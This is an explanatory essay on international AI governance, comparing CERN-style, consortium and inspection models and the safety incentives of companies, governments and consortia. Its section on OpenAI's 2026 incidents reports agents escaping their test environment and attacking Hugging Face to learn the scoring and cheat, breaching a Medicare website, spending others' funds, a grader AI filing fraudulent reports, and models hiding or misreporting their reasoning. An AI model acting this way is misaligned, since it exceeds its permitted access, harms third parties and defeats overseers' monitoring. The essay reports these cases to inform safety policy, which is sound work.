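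### A CERN for AI

CERN is a more popular model, partly because people use its name for very different plans. Some want a public institute for safety research, some want Europe to have its own AI industry, and others want all the leading developers to finish AGI together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is in the last group. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes him at Davos in January, where he was asked whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He said "I think so" and described an international CERN where the world's best minds would take the final steps toward AGI with scientific rigor.

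The most detailed European plan, *Building CERN for AI* from the think tank CFG, is much less ambitious. It proposes a laboratory for trustworthy AI that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Member countries would have ultimate control, advised by two independent expert boards. The laboratory would probably need about 200,000 advanced Nvidia chips on at most five sites, according to CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*.

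This laboratory would have no power to stop anyone else's training, and one of its aims is to make Europe more competitive, so it would add another developer to the race. It would also struggle to keep up, because Anthropic alone has committed well over ten times as much money to computing power. It might still produce useful safety research, and it would give European governments experts of their own.

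Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, supports a CERN for AI but thinks nobody has worked out the details. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he writes that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a plan that fits the interests of companies and governments. He also wants outsiders to be able to verify that a system is safe without weakening its security, which is hard in arms control as well.

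### Building AI or inspecting it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, after the failure of Baruch's plan. It sets safety standards and sends inspectors to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Countries run their own reactors, and the agency doesn't own the world's uranium or build bombs. An AI agency of this kind would try to keep anyone else from gaining a decisive AI lead by surprise, and would never hold one itself.

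| | MAGIC | European CERN for AI | Inspecting agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would join | Any country, starting with a few powerful ones | European countries and trusted partners | Any country that accepts inspection |
| Who would control the computers | The consortium | The laboratory, under its member countries | The companies and governments that own them now |
| Advanced training by others | Illegal, enforced through cloud companies and chip sales | Unaffected | Allowed within agreed limits |

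*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for an international inspection agency instead. Governments might pay for a CERN that is a new lab trying to catch up, but it would do little for safety. A CERN that combined a pause with a merger of the leading labs would help most, but their chief executives would probably never agree to it. The article proposes starting with an international agreement on "red lines" that no developer may cross, then creating an agency to verify it. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis called at a summit in India for something like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei called for red lines with enforcement.

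Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) similarly concludes from the Baruch Plan that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. An inspecting agency also makes it easier to decide who gives up what first, since the United States and China could accept inspectors at the same time without surrendering their models.

But the consultants' 1946 objections to inspection also apply to AI. The same chips can train a model to design drugs or to break into computer networks, so counting chips reveals little about what a lab is doing with them. Inspectors would have to understand the newest methods and have access to the models that labs use only in-house. Speed is also a problem. North Korea withdrew from the main nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but during an intelligence explosion, a country that expelled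 its inspectors might need only months to get far ahead.

An international inspecting agency and an international developer can also work together. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a plan in which the agency would let countries build up large amounts of computing power only if they made a verifiable commitment to safe practices. Countries that refused would face limits on chip imports. A CERN for AI would train frontier models in one facility and share them under the agency's supervision. By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban everyone from building superintelligence, so there would be no international developer to control.

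### What governments agreed to in 2026

China has gone furthest in setting up a new institution. On July 16, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported. The organization is outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

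The organization's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all of humanity. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places in AI training courses for people from developing countries over five years. For those countries, the training may be more useful than a vote in an AGI project that doesn't exist. But China is the only founder reported to have labs near the frontier, and without the United States, the organization can't set limits for the leading labs.

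Trump and Xi discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in September. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next round was due in November.

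An AI communication channel between the US and China could be valuable if, for instance, a swarm of American AI agents accidentally attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. But the channel doesn't limit what either country may build. Trump and Xi also seem to disagree about the danger. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) noted that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that it must develop under human control.

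Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most recent proposal on November 30. He wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
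- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding partly to a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute was due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The third guardrail is closest to an inspecting agency, although Burnham has not proposed giving such an agency the power to halt a training run.

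None of these three efforts creates a joint developer. If one company or country gained a decisive lead in the next few months, the other governments would have a phone line and some shared principles, but no part in the leader's AI project.

### One builder for the whole world

A joint developer open to all countries would have a better claim to legitimacy than a coalition whose founders have about 9 percent of the world's population. Forethought accepts this when it compares its own coalition plan with a UN-led project, and adds that the UN project would be more likely to include China and so to avoid a race or a war. It still prefers the coalition, which it considers more feasible, less prone to Security Council stalemate and less likely to require concessions to authoritarian countries.

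Membership is an imperfect measure of legitimacy. If each country had one vote, India would have no more say than Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. If votes followed population, China and India would together have about a third of the votes. Many governments also don't answer to their citizens, so people could go unrepresented even if every government had a vote.

Deadlock would be common if the great powers had vetoes. If five of them had to approve each decision, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. If the body needed approval to train a stronger model, deadlock would mean a pause, which people worried about safety might welcome. Deadlock would be more dangerous if the body needed approval to punish a country for training in secret, because the country would go unpunished. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for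 this reason, which is partly why the Soviet Union rejected his plan. The United States and China would probably both insist on a veto today.

Concessions to authoritarian states could affect what the AI does and who gets it. China's government would be unlikely to join a project whose AI helped Chinese citizens organize against it, and might want one that helped to monitor them. The members could avoid some of these disputes by sharing only medicines and other scientific results, as MAGIC would do at first. The disputes would return once the members had general-purpose AI, because a system that can do any office job could also be used to read everyone's messages. But if China stays out, it will develop its own AI, and its government alone will set the rules for it.

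A world monopoly would concentrate power more than any other arrangement, because it would have neither outside suppliers nor competitors. Outside countries could threaten to stop supplying a single nation's project, and a coalition would still have China as a rival. The monopoly's staff would also have less leverage than OpenAI's had in 2023, when Microsoft offered them jobs, because no other lab could legally hire them to do the same work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten labs.

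The negotiators of the 1940s worried about this too. Baruch wanted to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country could gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own territory. The UN commission later proposed that the treaty should set the principles for where to put them, because it didn't trust the authority with that decision. Spreading AI data centers around the world would also keep any one host from controlling them all, but it would carry the same risk of theft as MacAskill's plan. Someone who stole the consortium's best model could start using it the same day, whereas a thief who took uranium from one of Baruch's plants would have needed months to make a bomb.

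## Safety incentives of companies, governments and consortia compared

Spreading data centers around the world does not reduce the risk that a developer fails to control its AI. How hard a developer works to prevent that depends partly on what it gains by being careful and what it would lose in an accident. Both differ between companies, governments and consortia.

### What each would lose by an accident

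A company loses sales when it holds back a model that its rivals would release, but accidents also cost it money. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned run on hold after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

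Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion. If removing the risk cost $20 billion, they would lose money by paying for it, even though the world as a whole would gain $80 billion. Reputation doesn't close this gap, because customers can punish a company only for accidents they hear about.

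A government has more reason than a company does to consider harm to its whole population, since the victims can vote. But it also wants AI for national security, so its officials would weigh the risk of an accident against the risk of letting a rival get ahead. It can also classify information about an accident, and voters won't hold anyone responsible for an accident they never hear about.

A consortium's vetoes and slow decisions delay a dangerous training run if members must agree to start it, but prolong the run if they must agree to stop it. Members also share the blame if a run causes harm, so each may leave the safety checks to the others. In a consortium of nine countries, a minister who voted for the run can tell voters that the other eight approved it too.

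### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how competition affects caution. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and the outcome depends on four things:

- Skill is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill counts for more than cutting corners does.
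- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Hostility, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0, it is as happy with a rival's success as with its own. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- Risk depends on the winner's precautions. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

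A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to finish first, but if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely. Each team chooses the level of precaution that is best for it, given what the others do.

In an example with two completely hostile teams (*e* = 1), team A has a skill of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, out of a maximum of 1. Team A wins in all of the following cases, but the danger depends on what the teams know.

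If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. Here *s* is 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses a safety level equal to that skill divided by *en* − *e* + 1, which is 2 here. A therefore chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.3, and the chance of a disaster rises to 60 percent.

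If both teams know both skills, A's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, or 0.2. At that level, B could at best tie, even if it dropped every precaution. The chance of a disaster is now 80 percent.

Knowing more made this race more dangerous because A found out how close B was. If B's skill had been only 0.1, A would have learned that it could maintain a safety level of 0.7 without losing. The table gives the average risk over all possible skills, calculated with the paper's formulas.

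| Teams | Maximum skill | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages are not forecasts, but the direction of each effect is informative. The risk falls when teams are less hostile to each other and when the technology rewards skill more than shortcuts. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with a maximum skill of 5 and hostility of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

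Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives in this model. AI labs are far from ignorant, since they can test one another's products on the day of release. They know less about the models their rivals keep in-house, which might reduce the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues caution that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that it impedes robust public debate about the risks.

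Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind also led people to choose the unsafe option. But the risk in the experiment was private, whereas an AI disaster would also harm people who had no part in the race.

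### What a state or a consortium would change

State control would reduce the number of teams but might make them more hostile. Suppose two national projects with a hostility of 1 replace five companies with a hostility of 0.5. The average risk of disaster falls from 60 to 50 percent if nobody knows any team's skill, and from 72 to 67 percent if each team knows only its own. It stays at about 67 percent if every team knows all the teams' skills. The added hostility cancels nearly all the benefit of having fewer teams. The model also leaves out hostility above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Companies are unlikely to feel that way about each other, but governments at war might.

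A single worldwide consortium would have no competitors, so in the model it would take complete precautions and the risk would be zero. That result depends on the generous assumptions that the only drawback of precautions is lost speed and that complete precautions always work. A real consortium could be careful and still make a mistake. To avoid a race, it would also have to remain the only team. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programs could afford to build a frontier model today, but their number gives a rough idea of how many groups a consortium might have to watch.

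The assumption that a disaster gives everyone a payoff of 0 fits a government better than a company. Because shareholders have limited liability, they would choose too little safety even without a rival. But a government might also give less weight to an accident whose victims were mostly foreigners.

The model has no regulator, and adding one changes the result more than changing the owners does. If a regulator required both A and B to keep their safety at 0.9 or higher, neither would lose its position by being careful. A would still win because of its greater skill, and the risk would be 10 percent, however much the teams knew about each other. Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to achieve a similar result without a regulator, but it depends on recruits and customers, whom the model leaves out.

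A regulator with authority over only A would do less good. A's score would be 0.8 − 0.9, or −0.1, so B could win with any safety level below 0.7. If B chose the highest level that still let it win, the risk would be a little over 30 percent. That is lower than without any regulation, but the less skilled and less careful team would have the AI. An American regulator with no authority over Chinese labs is in roughly this position, though a Chinese lab could take advantage only if it were close enough behind.

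### Nuclear reactors that changed hands

Other dangerous industries offer evidence about how owners treat safety in practice. After American states deregulated their electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the buyers had to earn a profit in a competitive market. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety.

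In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those the utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry. For instance, if yearly incidents fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, two of the four fewer incidents at the sold reactors would be attributed to the sale.

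Hausman reports that safety improved at the sold reactors, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers found that the sales also increased output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Hausman's explanation for the safety improvement is that a running reactor is very profitable, and an incident can shut it down for a long time.

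The improvement may have been smaller than it first seemed. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected what it identified as problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller and less significant effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect became statistically insignificant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. A cautious reading is that there is no sign the profit motive made the reactors less safe.

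Hausman mainly tested whether market competition was more dangerous than regulated prices, so the study also doesn't compare companies with governments. Benson (2019) points out in *Unbundling the Atom* that the term "public utility" refers to the service a utility provides, so a public utility can be privately owned.

The result applies only partly to AI. A reactor earns money by running steadily, while an AI lab earns it largely by offering better models. A government regulator can also close a reactor, but no American regulator has comparable authority over an AI lab's training runs. OpenAI kept selling its products throughout the July incident. Hausman warns that the finding might not hold under a weaker regulator, and that an owner who expected to close a plant soon might skip repairs. Her data also can't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, which is the risk that matters most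 for AI.

Reactor operators also watch one another. Wolak and Taylor attribute part of the industry's success to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit that the operators sponsor and that monitors them closely. If a severe accident at any plant exceeded that plant's own insurance, American law would require all the operators to contribute, so each has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. AI labs have no similar insurance pool, and the White House accord requires each company only to promise audits of itself.

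### How well public agencies obey the law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares publicly and privately owned organizations that do the same work under the same environmental laws. It uses air pollution records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, and drinking water records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and about 89 percent of the water utilities. The analysis accounts for differences such as facility size and the income of the surrounding area.

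Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) found that public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to be violating air pollution rules and 20 percent more likely to have a high-priority violation. In absolute terms, each gap was about one percentage point. Public water utilities also had more violations, particularly of testing and reporting rules. They had about 0.18 more of those a year than private utilities, in a sample that averaged 0.69. Regulators were less likely to impose severe penalties on public agencies than on private firms.

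Konisky and Teodoro think penalties have less effect on public agencies than on private companies. A company that must install a filter can often raise its prices to pay for it, but an agency may have to ask politicians for the money. Fining an agency takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and closing the agency is rarely realistic. The agency can also ask its political allies for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over a dam that threatened an endangered species, and then got Congress to exempt the dam.

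These results concern ordinary pollution, mostly by local agencies that weren't racing anyone, and the differences are too small to show that governments are reckless. The explanation is more useful for AI than the percentages, because a national AI project would have far more powerful allies than a local water utility. A regulator who could fine Google would find it much harder to stop a project that the president considered essential for beating China.

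### The nuclear weapons plants

The American nuclear weapons complex raced a rival in secret, with very little outside supervision. In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst describe the Energy Department's nuclear sites as the worst hazardous waste problems in the country. At Hanford, in Washington State, the government made plutonium for the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, and left roughly 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks. Officials have suspected more than 60 of the tanks of leaking. Cleaning up all the department's sites will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

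For decades, the US Energy Department and its predecessors both ordered nuclear weapons and supervised safety at the plants that made them. The department maintained that the federal hazardous waste law didn't apply to those plants, but a federal court disagreed in 1984. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, and the company that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. In 1992 Congress clarified that states could fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste rules.

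Private contractors operated these plants, but using them did not make up for the missing regulator. This matters for Aschenbrenner's plan for an AI project, in which labs do the work and the government directs it. But waste usually leaks slowly, and outsiders had decades to discover it and force a cleanup. They might not have that long with an AI that escaped control. Early ignorance about radioactive waste also contributed to the damage, so secrecy and racing don't explain all of it.

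### The halt at ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France that belongs to the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. The members agreed that it would follow French nuclear safety law. In January 2022 the French regulator refused to let ITER start welding together the large steel sections of the reactor vessel, a step that is hard to reverse. The regulator wanted better evidence that the shielding would protect people from radiation and that the foundations could carry the reactor's weight. It was also concerned that the edges of some sections didn't fit together as designed.

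ITER stopped, although its members included several of the world's most powerful governments. Workers later removed an installed section to repair it. In 2024 the project postponed the start of its research from 2025 to 2034, though the pandemic and other manufacturing faults also contributed to the delay. Members supply much of the reactor as finished parts instead of money, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible when the parts don't fit.

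ITER is an encouraging precedent for a joint AI project because the host country's regulator stopped the consortium before it took a dangerous step. But no member expected to gain power over the others through ITER, and no rival was about to finish first. The members lost money and time because of the delay. If the United States hosted an AI consortium, an American regulator would have to halt a project that American officials might see as their only protection against China.

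### OpenAI's accidents in 2026

AI companies now have a safety record of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including an internal one that it didn't plan to release. The AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

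Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On July 20, a week after the break-in, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public a day later.

Better use of existing safeguards might have prevented the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp the significance. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI believes the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company has since required such monitoring for its stronger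 models and made it clearer who can stop a run. These changes slow its work, so the accident made OpenAI more careful, at least for a while.

METR's investigation was unusually open for the industry, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that some drafting decisions took into account the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders. Plane crash investigators don't face this risk, because an airline can't refuse to let them in.

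*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had listed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website despite the site's attempts to block it. In another, an agent spent someone else's cryptocurrency. In the latest case, from October 6, an AI that OpenAI uses to grade other AIs tried to submit fraudulent reports.

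The list doesn't show that OpenAI is less careful than its competitors, since a company that published nothing would have a clean record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and have the worst ones investigated in more depth. Without common reporting rules, a company that looks hard for accidents and admits them will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

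### The late warning to Australia

On June 19, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. This was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded it. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

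The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness in its website after five days, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026) reported that Albanese told OpenAI he was disappointed.

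The longest delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. A rule requiring labs to monitor every test might have shortened it, but a legal deadline for reporting known incidents would not have. The nine days the warning spent inside the government suggest that a regulator also needs staff who read such warnings at once, because much could happen in that time during an intelligence explosion.

### What employees fear

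Sources told Mills that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI don't think their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety and no longer understood how severe the risks were.

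The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, these sources have seen models that outsiders can't test. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack supports that point, since the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

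OpenAI's leaders seem to share some of the concern. In September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the company wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A company that believes this and still competes is in much the same position as a team in the race model.

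### Whether the regulator matters more than the owner

The cases suggest that safety depends more on whether an independent body has the power to stop the work than on who owns the project. The safest projects did not all have the same kind of owner.

| Case | Owner | Who could stop the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors sold by utilities | Companies | Federal nuclear regulator | Safety was no worse and perhaps better |
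| Public power plants, hospitals and waterworks | Governments, mostly local | Environmental regulators, who seldom close a public agency | Slightly more violations than at private ones |
| Nuclear weapons plants | US government | For decades, mainly the agency that ran them | Severe contamination |
| ITER | Seven members | French nuclear regulator | The regulator stopped the assembly |
| OpenAI's July tests | Company | In practice, OpenAI | The company noticed the break-in a week later |

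*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American reactors, gives more direct evidence about regulation. It found that reactors whose operating licenses took 1 percent longer to arrive later reported about 0.4 percent fewer minor safety incidents a month. The study controlled for the reactors' technology and age, but reactors with slower licenses may have differed in other ways. It also measured minor incidents rather than meltdowns. The result suggests that a waiting period for AI could help if inspectors used the time to find faults.

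These five cases don't prove that the regulator matters more, because they are a small sample from different industries and no country has run the same AI project under different owners. The nuclear regulators also had decades of experience with reactors, whereas an AI regulator would have to judge models that their own developers don't fully understand.

Ownership still matters because it affects whether a regulator can be independent. A government can regulate a company as an outsider, but if it owns the AI project, the regulator and the project answer to the same president. Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that the regulator will then be more lenient. Wilson and Rachal, two political scientists they cite, concluded in 1977 that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible". In this respect, a private lab under a strong regulator has an advantage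 over a national project, although no such regulator exists yet.

A consortium could have a more independent regulator than a national project, because its members could appoint a country or agency that did not control the work. ITER's members did something similar when they accepted French law. For an AI project led by the United States, the equivalent would be to let an inspector from, for example, the Netherlands or Japan halt a training run in Texas. The US government would probably find that hard to accept, but the arrangement would make the other members' votes worth more, since they would no longer have to rely on the Americans to report their own accidents.
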